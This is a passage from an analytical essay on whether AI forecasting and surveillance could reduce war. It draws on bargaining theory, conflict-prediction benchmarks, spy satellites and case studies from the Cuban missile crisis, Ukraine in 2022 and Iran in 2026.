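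Hegre and colleagues give an example with two forecasts, scored so that lower is better. The first gives a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 101 deaths. The second gives a 50 percent chance of no deaths and a 50 percent chance of 120 deaths. If nobody dies, the first scores about 1 and the second scores 30. If 101 people die, the first scores about 82 and the second still scores 30. Over one quiet month and one violent month, the second forecast has the better average, 30 against 41. But if only one month in 100 is violent, the first averages 1.8 and the second still averages 30. So when most months are quiet, a forecaster who predicts violence too often gets a worse average score.

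### Do they beat a simple guess?

A forecasting system should at least do better than assuming that nothing will change. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models failed this test on common measures, though some passed. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* concludes that models could pick up some real signals months ahead, but that there is probably a limit to how accurate they can be because conflicts are inherently uncertain.

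For the newer challenge, Hegre and colleagues scored several simple forecasts for 2018 to 2023. Each forecast could use data only up to October of the previous year. The table gives their country-level CRPS.

| Simple forecast | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
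| Same range as the country's last 12 known months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

"No change" did well in 2019, but in 2023 it did much worse than predicting no deaths anywhere. One very bloody October can spoil its forecasts for the whole following year. The best of these methods overall, which PRIO calls Conflictology, takes a country's last 12 months as the range of what might happen next. Its average error was only 13 percent lower than that of predicting no deaths anywhere. Knowing where people had recently been dying helped so little because a few sudden surges, mostly in Ethiopia and Ukraine, account for much of the error.

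The competing teams also found Conflictology hard to beat. They submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and grid squares.

A model from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich later finished first among the entries for grid squares. In tests on 2018 to 2023, its error was 5 to 98 percent lower than that of a "no change" forecast, depending on the year. Its gains over the best simple forecast of each year were small, with an error about 10 percent lower in 2018 and less than half a percent lower in 2021 and 2022. The gains came mainly from places where violence did occur. The model was better at forecasting where people would die than when.

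### Continuing wars and new wars

Most of these systems' skill comes from the tendency of violence to continue or return. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had the most, with 57,166, followed by Israel and Palestine, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. All six were already violent, so a forecaster could have named them from the previous year's news. A predicted worldwide total like CAST's could also be nearly right even if the system missed a new war entirely.

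New wars are much harder to forecast. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, point out that peaceful countries have a low baseline risk of conflict and lack the best predictor, recent violence. Hegre and colleagues found that even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

News can help forecast wars because it often reports tensions before anyone is killed. ConflictForecast publishes one model that uses only news and another that also uses the history of violence. The combined model has more data about each country, but partly for that reason it reacts less strongly to changes in reporting. For a country that has been at peace for decades, the news-only model might give a clearer warning but also more false alarms.

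Forecasts tend to be most accurate for wars that have already lasted years, where the private information that bargaining theory treats as a cause of war matters least. Powell argued that after several years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve. Forecasts are weakest before a first clash, when the two sides still have the most to learn about each other.

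### Wars between states

The basic bargaining theory is about states, but the public systems mostly forecast civil wars and other violence within countries. Mueller and colleagues state that ConflictForecast does not predict invasions of one country by another. VIEWS counts deaths in wars between states, but such wars are so rare that it has few examples to learn from.

The rarity of war also makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose that 1 pair of states in 1,000 goes to war in a given year, and that a system catches 90 percent of the wars and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the peaceful pairs. Among 100,000 pairs, it would catch 90 of the 100 wars but also give 999 false alarms for the 99,900 peaceful pairs. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 1 in 12, would be right.

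Such a system would still be valuable, because an alarm raises the estimated risk of war from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent. That is enough to justify sending diplomats but not mobilizing an army. For half of its alarms to be right, the system would have to give a false alarm for fewer than 1 in 1,000 peaceful pairs.

Good test results can hide this problem. *Catching the trigger*, a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS, applies machine learning to conflict between states. Half of its 9,736 cases are conflicts and half are peaceful. Researchers often balance their data so that an algorithm has enough conflicts to learn from. But on a balanced test, 99 percent of the alarms from the system in the example would be right. In real use, the same system would be no worse at telling the two apart, but most of its alarms would be false because it would face 999 peaceful pairs for every war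 instead of one.

Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by looking only at states already in a crisis. By IGCC's count, a little over 40 percent of international crises since 1945 escalated to serious clashes or war, so escalation is not rare in this group. But a 1 percent false alarm rate is achievable mainly because most pairs of states, such as Norway and Paraguay, obviously won't fight. In a crisis, pairs that won't fight look much like pairs that will, since both are making threats and moving troops. If the system still caught 90 percent of the escalations but gave false alarms in 30 percent of the other crises, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. That is better than the 40 percent base rate, but a third of the alarms would still be false.

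### Language models against human forecasters

Statistical systems forecast the same few outcomes every month. Language models can attempt almost any forecasting question, such as whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by June, and can use the latest news to do so. This makes them much more like human political forecasters, so the two can be compared directly.

Comparing AI with human forecasters requires questions about the future, because a model's training data may already contain the outcomes of past events. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. In its first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that result is a poor guide to how they compare with experts now.

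Tournaments test whole forecasting systems on the same principle. In one run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, 19 bots shared $30,000 in prizes (*Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*, 2025). A prize shows that a bot did well against other bots, which is a lower bar than matching the best human forecasters, and the questions cover far more than war.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language models on forecasting armed conflict. Given 60 days of evidence about a country, the models predict whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130 percent of the recent two-week level. The evidence includes conflict statistics, topics in the news, the predictions of two older machine-learning models, and how much those predictions differ. The main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. Violence escalated in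 21 percent of them, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 79 percent of the time.

That is a sensible test of whether AI can tell when a war is about to get worse. But all five countries already had serious fighting, so it shows little about whether AI can forecast the start of a war, which matters more for prevention. The cases run from late 2023 to early 2026, and a model's training data could include the outcomes of some of them. A second set of 300 cases covers 12 other countries, including Poland, which provides some check on whether the method works in a peaceful country.

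### Can anyone test a forecast of a great-power war?

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the bargaining theory, doubts that AI will ever predict particular wars. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even an AI far more intelligent than people could not predict whether the United States and China will fight in 2028. A war depends on a vast number of small interactions, most of them invisible, and the number grows exponentially as the forecast extends further ahead. A commander could also defeat any prediction by choosing a plan at random. Fearon compares the task to predicting next week's winning lottery number, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day far in the future.

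A forecast can be useful without being certain if its probabilities are reliable, as in weather forecasting. But Fearon argues that military forecasts usually concern events for which there are no real test data. Analysts have to rely on models and simulations built on many assumptions. AI may improve these, but it will be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts are better or badly misleading.

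Even decades of outcomes may barely show which of two AI systems is better at forecasting a rare war. Suppose one system puts the risk of a war between two great powers at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 2 percent. If 20 years pass without a war, the first will have given that outcome an 82 percent chance and the second 67 percent. The evidence would favor the first by only about 1.2 to 1, and both systems would be long obsolete by then.

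The measured results support Fearon on point predictions. Even with thousands of past cases to learn from, the best models struggle to predict when violence will surge, and they often do little better than forecasts based on last year's record. On probabilities, Fearon is right about great-power war, but his argument is weaker for other kinds of conflict. Researchers can check VIEWS forecasts against outcomes in many countries every month, and they can test a language model on hundreds of ForecastBench questions. A forecaster that has done well on border clashes, coups and ceasefires deserves more trust on a question about a great-power war than one with no record. How much more is unclear, because a great-power war may not follow the same patterns, and researchers can't test whether it does unless one happens.

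A single correct forecast proves very little without a long record of others. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that the American company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty four months in advance." The company says its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages. Such a forecast would be impressive, since it would predate most of the American government's public warnings. But Rhombus sells predictions to governments, and the claim comes without a list of the company's other forecasts. If the system also gave 80 percent to several invasions that never happened, the figure means little. Even if the claim is accurate, the invasion is only two-to-one evidence in favor of a forecaster who said 80 percent over one who said 40 percent.

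### Why a predictor is not a lever

If a system could predict wars reliably, people could also use it to look for changes that would prevent them. *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence* (Marwala 2017) describes an experiment that used a neural network in this way. Marwala and a colleague trained the network to predict conflict between pairs of states from seven facts about each pair in the year before. Three were beyond anyone's control, such as the distance between the capitals. The other four were how democratic the states were, whether they were allies, how much they depended on trade with each other, and their relative capabilities.

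For each of 286 past conflicts, a search algorithm looked for changes to these four inputs that would make the network predict peace. Changing only the alliance was enough in 77 percent of the conflicts, only the level of democracy in 90 percent, only trade in 98 percent, and only capabilities in 99 percent. When the algorithm could change all four, the network predicted peace every time, and Marwala concludes that all 286 conflicts "could have been avoided."

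The experiment does not support that conclusion, because it shows only that the network's prediction changes when someone edits its inputs. States tend to ally with countries they already get on with, which may be why allies rarely fight. If so, an alliance is a good sign of peace, but persuading two enemies to sign a treaty would not give them the friendly relations that usually come before one. Similarly, a fall in trade may precede a war because the states already expect to fight.

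Changing rivals' relative capabilities is an even more doubtful way to prevent war, because it could provoke one. An adviser who followed the network and tried to alter the balance might give the declining state a reason to attack, much as Russia's growth made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war in 1914.

Mueller and colleagues note that factors researchers have identified as causes of conflict often add little to a forecast. Changes in commodity prices, for example, are central to research on why conflicts start but barely help to predict outbreaks. To find out what prevents violence, researchers have to compare places that faced a similar risk but responded differently. Forecasts can help by showing which places were at similar risk. Mueller and Rauh used forecasts in this way and found that power-sharing agreements reduced the occurrence of violence by 8 percent and its intensity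 by 18 percent, on average.

Rivals most need to know what settlement the other side would accept, and even a perfectly reliable forecast of war would not give them that. Suppose a system forecasts a 50 percent chance of war between states A and B this year. The risk might come from A's doubts about B's resolve, or from B's fear that A will soon be too strong to resist. A couldn't tell from the figure whether to offer more land or a guarantee, or how much of either would be enough. In the earlier example of A's two demands, the 50 percent was the chance that B was resolute and would fight if A demanded 0.9, which A already knew when it chose to make that demand.

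A separate forecast for each possible demand would be far more useful. If A learned from a system that this particular B would fight over a demand of 0.9 but accept one of 0.6, A would know B's resolve and make the smaller demand. But these forecasts are even harder to test than ordinary ones, because A makes only one demand and nobody sees how B would have answered the others.

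## Did satellites and other advances in surveillance make war rarer?

Spy satellites are the closest precedent for AI that monitors a rival's forces. Before 1960, a government that wanted to count missiles deep inside a hostile country had to depend on agents, defectors and illegal flights. Since then, the United States, then the Soviet Union, and later a growing number of other countries have photographed military sites from orbit. If better information about military strength prevents wars, satellites should have prevented some.

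### Fewer bloody disputes

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for such an effect among pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They collected new data on which countries had their own reconnaissance satellites and compared it with the record of militarized disputes. Many of these disputes consist of a threat or a show of force in which nobody dies, so Early and Gartzke studied only those with high casualties. Within each pair, they distinguished the potential attacker from the potential target.

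A pair of states was significantly less likely to have a serious dispute if either had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, not that the difference was large. Even a large effect would prevent few disputes in any one year. If satellites halved a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, they would prevent one serious dispute a year among 2,000 pairs.

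The two researchers explain in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the result held when they accounted for other explanations, including each country's power, the distance between the two countries, their alliances and any continuing rivalry. Without these controls, the comparison would mean little, because distant countries and allies rarely fight, with or without satellites.

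They also ran a limited test of commercial satellite images, which became widely available only around 2000. Writing in Good Authority, a political science publication, they report some evidence that these images also reduce the risk of attack. That result rests on about ten years of data, but commercial images are the closer parallel to AI, which also lets countries without their own satellites learn more from images they can buy.

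### What else could explain the pattern?

Countries with spy satellites are unusual in other ways. For most of the period only a few countries had them, and those countries were rich or powerful enough to build rockets. The first three, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons before they had satellites. Nuclear weapons could produce much the same pattern, because they give other states a strong reason to avoid a bloody fight with a country that has them.

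Researchers can adjust for nuclear weapons, but the adjustment works well only if enough countries have nuclear weapons or spy satellites but not both. Several countries had nuclear weapons for years before they had spy satellites, but hardly any had spy satellites without nuclear weapons until Japan launched its first in 2003, near the end of the data. Ordinary measures of national power don't solve this problem, because they count things like soldiers, steel and energy, not nuclear weapons.

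Timing also complicates a simple comparison of cases with and without satellites. No country had a working spy satellite until August 1960, so the Korean War and every other conflict of the 1950s count as cases without them. If great powers later became more careful for some other reason, that change would look like an effect of satellites.

Countries often want satellites because they have dangerous enemies, which should make the owners look more warlike than other states. The finding that they had fewer serious disputes is more impressive given this likely bias in the opposite direction.

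Researchers might get a cleaner test by comparing the years after failed first satellite launches with the years after successful ones, since whether a launch succeeds depends partly on luck. But few countries have tried to launch a satellite, and serious disputes are so rare that the comparison would probably be inconclusive. There is fairly good evidence that countries with satellites had fewer bloody disputes, but much weaker evidence that the satellites were the reason.

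### Less surprise or less ignorance?

If satellites did prevent wars, they may have done so by making surprise attacks harder rather than by reducing private information. Early and Gartzke put most weight on surprise in their Lowy Institute article. An army that masses for an invasion in view of satellites loses much of the benefit of attacking first, and its commanders know this in advance. A country that expects to see an attack coming also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

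The bargaining model shows why this is a separate mechanism. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, war costs each 0.1, and whichever side attacks without warning wins 70 percent of the time. Each can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from striking first, and no division gives both that much. War can therefore follow even when both sides know all the facts. Fearon treated this as a commitment problem, because neither side can convincingly promise not to strike first.

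Now suppose both sides have satellites, so an attacker loses surprise and wins only half the time. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, and any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. The satellites have prevented a war without revealing anything about either side's strength or resolve.

Early and Gartzke's other mechanism does involve private information. A spy's discovery, like the secret battle plan Lake and Wan describe, loses its value once the rival hears of it, so a government tends to save it for an attack. Satellites work in the open, and a country cannot easily hide from them even when it knows they are overhead. An advantage that both sides can see and neither can quickly undo is more likely to lead to concessions than to war.

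Their results don't settle which mechanism matters more. The finding that countries with satellites suffer fewer attacks fits the first mechanism, because a target's satellites make a surprise attack harder. But serious disputes were also rarer when only the potential attacker had satellites. That fits the second mechanism better, because an attacker's own satellites don't make its surprise attack harder. However, a country strong enough to have satellites may also be strong enough to get its way by threats.

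If satellites mainly prevented surprise, faster image analysis by AI could make war less likely by giving defenders earlier warning, even if no AI system could judge a leader's resolve. It would do much less to prevent wars that begin after months of open threats.

### The end of the missile gap

Early in the Cold War, aerial photographs replaced some of the United States' guesses about Soviet forces. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how little American officials knew about the Soviet Union after 1945. Their best maps of some regions dated from the time of the tsars, and the Soviet secret police caught most of the agents they sent. In 1956 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 modern M-4 bombers. When U-2 spy planes photographed the main Soviet strategic airfields, the pictures showed no M-4s.

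This evidence did not settle the argument in Washington about a "bomber gap". The flights violated Soviet airspace, so President Eisenhower kept them secret even from members of Congress. Many members doubted conclusions when they couldn't learn the source, and Congress kept military spending high. A government may know a fact and still be unable to convince others of it, including its own legislators.

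The fear then moved from bombers to missiles. In February 1960, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States as early as 1961. The first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona program, returned its film that August. As photographs came in, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25. By 1962, American analysts had found only six such missiles in the Soviet Union.

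This correction was unusual in the bargaining model because the Americans had been underrating their chances, whereas Blainey blamed war on rivals who both overrate theirs. Suppose the Americans put their chance of winning at 40 percent, and the Soviets, who knew how few missiles they had, also put their own at 40 percent. The two estimates add up to only 80 percent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. Learning the truth would raise the American estimate to 60 percent. A deal would still be possible, but the United States would expect better terms.

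So if the end of the missile gap made war less likely, it must have been mainly by calming American fears. Muszyński-Sulima argues that it did. Some American officers, including Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, had urged the government to consider attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and Muszyński-Sulima credits Corona with ending serious talk of such an attack. The timing fits only loosely, since most of the article's examples come from the Truman years and the early 1950s, well before Corona. Soviet archives on the subject are still mostly closed, so little is known about how satellites affected decisions in Moscow.

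Crises continued. East Germany built the Berlin Wall a year after Corona's first photographs, and the Cuban missile crisis came a year after that. The United States launched a satellite in late September 1962 to look at Cuba, but thick cloud covered the island. A U-2 photographed the Soviet missiles there two weeks later. Exposing Soviet weakness may even have contributed to the crisis, because missiles in Cuba offered Khrushchev a quick way to threaten more American cities.

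Satellites were more useful once the crisis had begun. Pictures of Eastern Europe showed that some Soviet allies had only slightly raised the readiness of their forces. Muszyński-Sulima reports that this helped Kennedy judge, correctly, that Moscow was not preparing for a major war. The photographs may have made Washington less likely to overreact, though they had not prevented the confrontation.

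The effect on the arms race was also mixed. American military spending fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 to 1965. Between 1964 and 1965, the number of American long-range bombers fell from about 1,100 to 800, but the number of intercontinental missiles rose from 860 to 935. In 1964 the CIA could count Soviet missiles quite accurately, but it misjudged Soviet plans. It thought Moscow seemed to have ruled out matching the American arsenal because the United States would notice and respond. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

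### Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine even though its military buildup had been exposed, which counts against the idea that exposure prevents war. A few weeks before the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer gather an army in secret. Vladimir Putin did not deny the buildup, but he denied that it was preparation for an invasion. Early and Gartzke thought that an attack without surprise would need such a large force that its cost might make Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why.

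American and British intelligence agencies knew more than satellites could show, and their governments published much of it. In January 2022, Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament and said that Moscow was considering him as the head of a puppet government. In early February, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. Many observers still thought that Putin was bluffing to win concessions.

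Disclosure did have some effect. After the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote in 360info, a news service for academics, that the two governments had several times predicted how, when and where Russia would attack, and that Russian commanders had to adjust their plans. Outsiders can't easily check the effect on Russian planning. Pictures of the advancing columns led to condemnation and sanctions, and some people think the reaction was so fast and large because the images were widely available. Western imagery and intelligence also helped small Ukrainian units find and destroy Russian armor.

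These gains helped Ukraine fight and helped its friends agree on a response, but they did not prevent the war. Early and Gartzke compare satellites to security cameras, which deter many criminals but not all. The comparison is fair, since one war cannot disprove that satellites lower the average risk. But these disclosures were unlikely to change Putin's mind, because they revealed Russia's plans, which he already knew. He seems to have misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight and how much help it would get.

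The way Russia attacked points to that mistake. Its forces advanced on several fronts at once, long columns stalled on the roads to Kyiv, and within weeks Russia gave up in the north and concentrated on the east. A government that expected strong resistance would probably have attacked differently, or not at all. NATO members had threatened "severe economic consequences," but Putin had some reason to discount the threat, because the West had responded to the seizure of Crimea in 2014 with fairly limited sanctions.

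It is not clear who could have corrected Putin's underestimate of Ukraine. American officials who foresaw the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, so Ukraine's strength was not simply a secret that someone could have shared with Moscow. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that Moscow would choose another course. The French had a better idea of the harm, which led them to predict wrongly that Russia would not invade.

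Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is probably the best recent example of a war that a better capability estimate might have prevented. An AI system that correctly predicted Ukraine's resistance, and that Putin trusted, could have changed his decision. But it would have had to predict Ukrainian morale and Western willingness to send aid before either had faced such a test. There may also have been a commitment problem. Russia demanded that NATO rule out membership for Ukraine. If Putin feared that Ukraine would become harder to control as it moved closer to the West, he had a reason to attack that better information would not have removed.

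### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. Each side had plenty of information about the other's forces. *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (Brodersen, Gambrell and Lidman, 2026) reported that the United States was gathering a massive fleet of ships and aircraft in the region during the talks. Chinese companies were publishing pictures of it. *Missing Intelligence*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, credits American and Israeli agencies with years of "all-source intelligence dominance" over Iran. Just before the war, the CIA reportedly knew exactly where Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, was.

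Resolve was harder to observe than the buildup. Six days before the attack, *Iran* (Oelofse and Ford, 2026) reported that Steve Witkoff, one of the American negotiators, had said President Trump was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated" under the pressure of the buildup. Trump seems to have expected anyone who saw the fleet to give in. Iran's leaders may have thought the threat was a bluff, or they may have believed it and still preferred war to the American terms.

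The two sides also couldn't learn much from each other's statements. CBS News reported that Trump claimed Iran had never ruled out building a nuclear weapon, although its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had vowed shortly before that it would "under no circumstances" develop one. Iran would have had reason to make that promise whether or not it intended to keep it.

The American negotiators therefore tested Iran by offering it free nuclear fuel for the life of its program, according to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account of the decision for war. They reasoned that a country that wanted only electricity should accept, while one that wanted the option of a bomb would insist on enriching its own uranium. Iran refused and called the offer an assault on its dignity.

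Offering Iran fuel was a better test of its intentions than asking, but a refusal would not prove that it had hidden plans. A government that wanted only electricity might also refuse, because the United States could cut off the fuel later. Trump had already withdrawn from an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018. More intelligence about Iran's enrichment plants would not have shown whether a refusal came from hidden plans or from distrust.

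The same account describes what American leaders knew about the likely course of a war. On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump that bombing could destroy Iran's missile program in a few weeks and that the regime would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. He suggested that Iranians might then overthrow their government with Israeli help. American intelligence officers checked these claims overnight and concluded that the United States and Israel could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's military, but that the hopes for an uprising and a new government were detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical."

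General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, warned that a long campaign would use up scarce weapons and that Iran might block the strait. Trump dismissed that danger because he assumed Iran would give in first. Iran's weak response to American bombing in June 2025 had encouraged him, and so had the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro without an American death. In August, Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) reported that after six months of war and failed diplomacy, Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade.

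Much of this story comes from anonymous officials who spoke after the war had become difficult, and some of them want to be remembered as having had doubts. Still, the outline appears in several accounts. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also stresses that senior advisers had rejected the core of Netanyahu's case. So the American side made a serious mistake about Iran's resolve despite being warned. Caine had already told Trump that Iran might blockade the strait, so an AI system's prediction of a blockade would not have given him a new warning.

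Officials also had reasons to soften bad news. In 2025, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his post after a leaked assessment contradicted Trump's account of the June strikes, and RUSI suggests that the contradiction mattered more to his removal than the leak. In March 2026, intelligence chiefs testifying to Congress tried to avoid directly contradicting the president. A government that punishes analysts for unwelcome estimates can also ignore an AI system that produces them, or ask for a system that avoids them.

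Information can also get lost before it reaches commanders. The American military used AI to suggest about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. One missile hit a school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. An analyst had noted in 2019 that the site, which the military listed as a naval facility, had changed. But the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

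Better information could have produced a deal only if both governments still wanted one. After the last round in Geneva, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, spoke of "significant progress" and said that technical talks would follow in Vienna, as Al-Monitor's *US, Iran resume nuclear talks as Trump ratchets up war threats* (2026) reported. Witkoff and his fellow negotiator, Jared Kushner, were less hopeful, telling Trump that they could probably negotiate something but that it would take months.

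By then it may have been too late. Several advisers told the New York Times that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks earlier, and the talks gave the United States time to move more forces to the region. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran strikes spark accusations of bad-faith diplomatic negotiations* (2026) raised the question of whether the negotiations had been a ruse. If they were, Iran did not know that concessions might no longer prevent an attack, and the United States had a strong reason to hide this. Much less is known about what Iran's leaders expected. They planned to meet above ground in daylight, which suggests that they did not think an attack was imminent or did not realize how closely their enemies were watching. When American and Israeli officials learned of the meeting, they brought the attack forward.

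Netanyahu's main argument for acting quickly was that delay would let Iran build more missiles and protect its nuclear program. The argument did not depend on secret information, since everyone in the room understood that Iran could add missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. The same kind of fear of a rival's growing strength made German leaders willing to risk war in 1914. Better intelligence about Iran's factories would have made the trend clearer, and perhaps strengthened the argument for war. A deal would have needed some way to stop Iran from using its growing strength later, and some reason for Iran to believe that the United States would keep its own commitments.

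## Why would states go on hiding and bluffing?

Governments change their behavior when they know a rival is watching. They can build decoys, move work indoors or choose plans that nobody could predict. How much AI would reveal therefore depends partly on how much states gain by hiding things and how easily they can hide them once both sides have AI.

### Three motives

Fearon describes three reasons to mislead a rival. The most familiar is that bluffing can win concessions or deter a later challenge. In the earlier example of A's two demands, a reluctant B gained 0.3 of the prize by appearing resolute, so B would gain by spending anything less than that on defeating A's AI.

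A state may also bluff to influence states outside the dispute. Some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way, since if the United States had given in, other rivals might have concluded that it would not accept the losses of war. Fearon thinks the same logic can lead a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, to fight a losing war against a large one to become known as hard to subdue. This motive would remain even if the current opponent had an accurate estimate.

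The second motive is to avoid becoming vulnerable, as when a state hides its strength so that a rival can't prepare for its attack. This makes states' claims harder to correct for, because an analyst who discounts every claim as an exaggeration will underestimate the states that are hiding strength.

States also conceal their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor, as Bethmann Hollweg did in July 1914. They want to mislead allies, neutral countries and their own citizens as well as the rival. Cheap satellite images and AI to analyze them should make this harder. But in 2022 Putin could still deny that he planned to invade Ukraine, even though anyone could look at pictures of his army.

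### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War, which arose from competition over Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, but the Tsar and his advisers conceded almost nothing. They did not want a war, because it would draw resources away from more important places. But they were almost certain they would win, so they thought Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less. Most European observers also thought Russia was much stronger.

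Japan's leaders decided to go to war at an imperial council on 4 February 1904. Their chief of staff estimated a 50 percent chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon gives no exact figure for the Russians, but suppose they put their own chance at 90 percent. The two estimates would add up to 140 percent, which would rule out a deal unless the combined costs of war were at least 40 percent of the value of what was in dispute.

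The Japanese estimate was better informed. Through its intelligence service, Japan clearly understood Russia's strengths and weaknesses in the region, and the army based its plan of attack on this intelligence. Japanese leaders also knew how a decade of reform, training and investment had changed their largely untested army. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a similar understanding of that army.

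Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise, so it stood to gain by correcting Russia's mistake. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat the attack. Even the chief of staff's fifty-fifty estimate depended on attacking at once, so a long effort at persuasion would have worsened Japan's odds.

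AI might have helped the Russians correct part of their mistake. With modern images of Japanese exercises and a good model of how armies perform, their analysts could have raised their estimate of Japan's strength without relying on Japan's own claims. They would have had more trouble discovering the plan of attack, and if Japan had known that Russia had such tools, it would have worked harder to conceal its strength and its plan.

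### Secrets that states could safely prove

A commander can sometimes prove his strength while giving up almost nothing. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 24,000 Confederate troops surrounded a much smaller Union force at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off one attack, and he suspected that the latest demand for surrender was a bluff. He asked to see the army for himself, and a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder then surrendered without another battle.

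Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that states that could prove their strength in this way still choose to fight because a rival who doesn't know their plan may prepare for the wrong one. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies secretly built mobile harbors that let them supply an army without capturing a port. Germany would have moved its defenses if it had known. In 1945 American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They decided against this partly because Japan might have moved prisoners of war close to the likely targets.

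An example based on Lindsey's model shows how secrecy can be worth more than a settlement. Suppose state B has a secret method of attack that wins 80 percent of the time if state A has prepared for a different attack and 40 percent of the time if A has prepared for this one. If B reveals the method, A will prepare for it, and they will settle on a division that gives B 0.4 of what is in dispute. If B keeps the method secret and A is equally likely to prepare for either attack, B will win 60 percent of the time. Subtracting 0.1 for B's losses in the war leaves 0.5, so B does better to keep the secret and fight.

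A weak B can benefit from the same uncertainty. Suppose B has no special method and would win only 20 percent of the time if A knew this, but 40 percent of the time if A had moved troops to guard against such a method. If A is equally likely to have moved troops or not, fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, the same as B would get by admitting its weakness and settling. So a weak B may fight too, and war can follow when A overestimates its rival. In the simpler bargaining model, overestimating a rival only leads a state to offer more.

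In Lindsey's model, states can choose whether to reveal what they know. If AI let state A discover state B's plan against B's will, B would lose that choice, and in the model there is no war once A knows everything. But governments guard secret technologies and plans of attack most carefully.

### How states without secrets acquire them

The states in these examples already have something to hide, but *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) starts with two states that have no private information. Each decides how much to invest in its military, and then they bargain. If the talks fail, they fight, and the result depends on what each has built. Meirowitz and Sartori find that, across a large class of such models, the states keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

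A simplified version in which only B can arm shows how this can happen. The prize is worth 1, and war would cost each side 0.1. B can spend 0.05 on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent. A offers B a share of the prize without seeing whether B has armed. Before subtracting the weapons' cost, war is worth 0.5 to an armed B and 0.3 to an unarmed one, so A's sensible offers are 0.5 and 0.3.

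| | A offers B 0.5 | A offers B 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B has armed | B accepts; B gets 0.45 after paying for arms, A gets 0.5 | War; B gets 0.45 after paying for arms, A gets 0.3 |
| B has not armed | B accepts; B gets 0.5, A gets 0.5 | B accepts; B gets 0.3, A gets 0.7 |

Each side has a reason to exploit anything the other does predictably. If B were sure of the higher offer, it would save its money and not arm. But if A expected B not to arm, it would make the lower offer. If B expected the lower offer, it would arm and fight, and if A expected that, it would go back to the higher offer.

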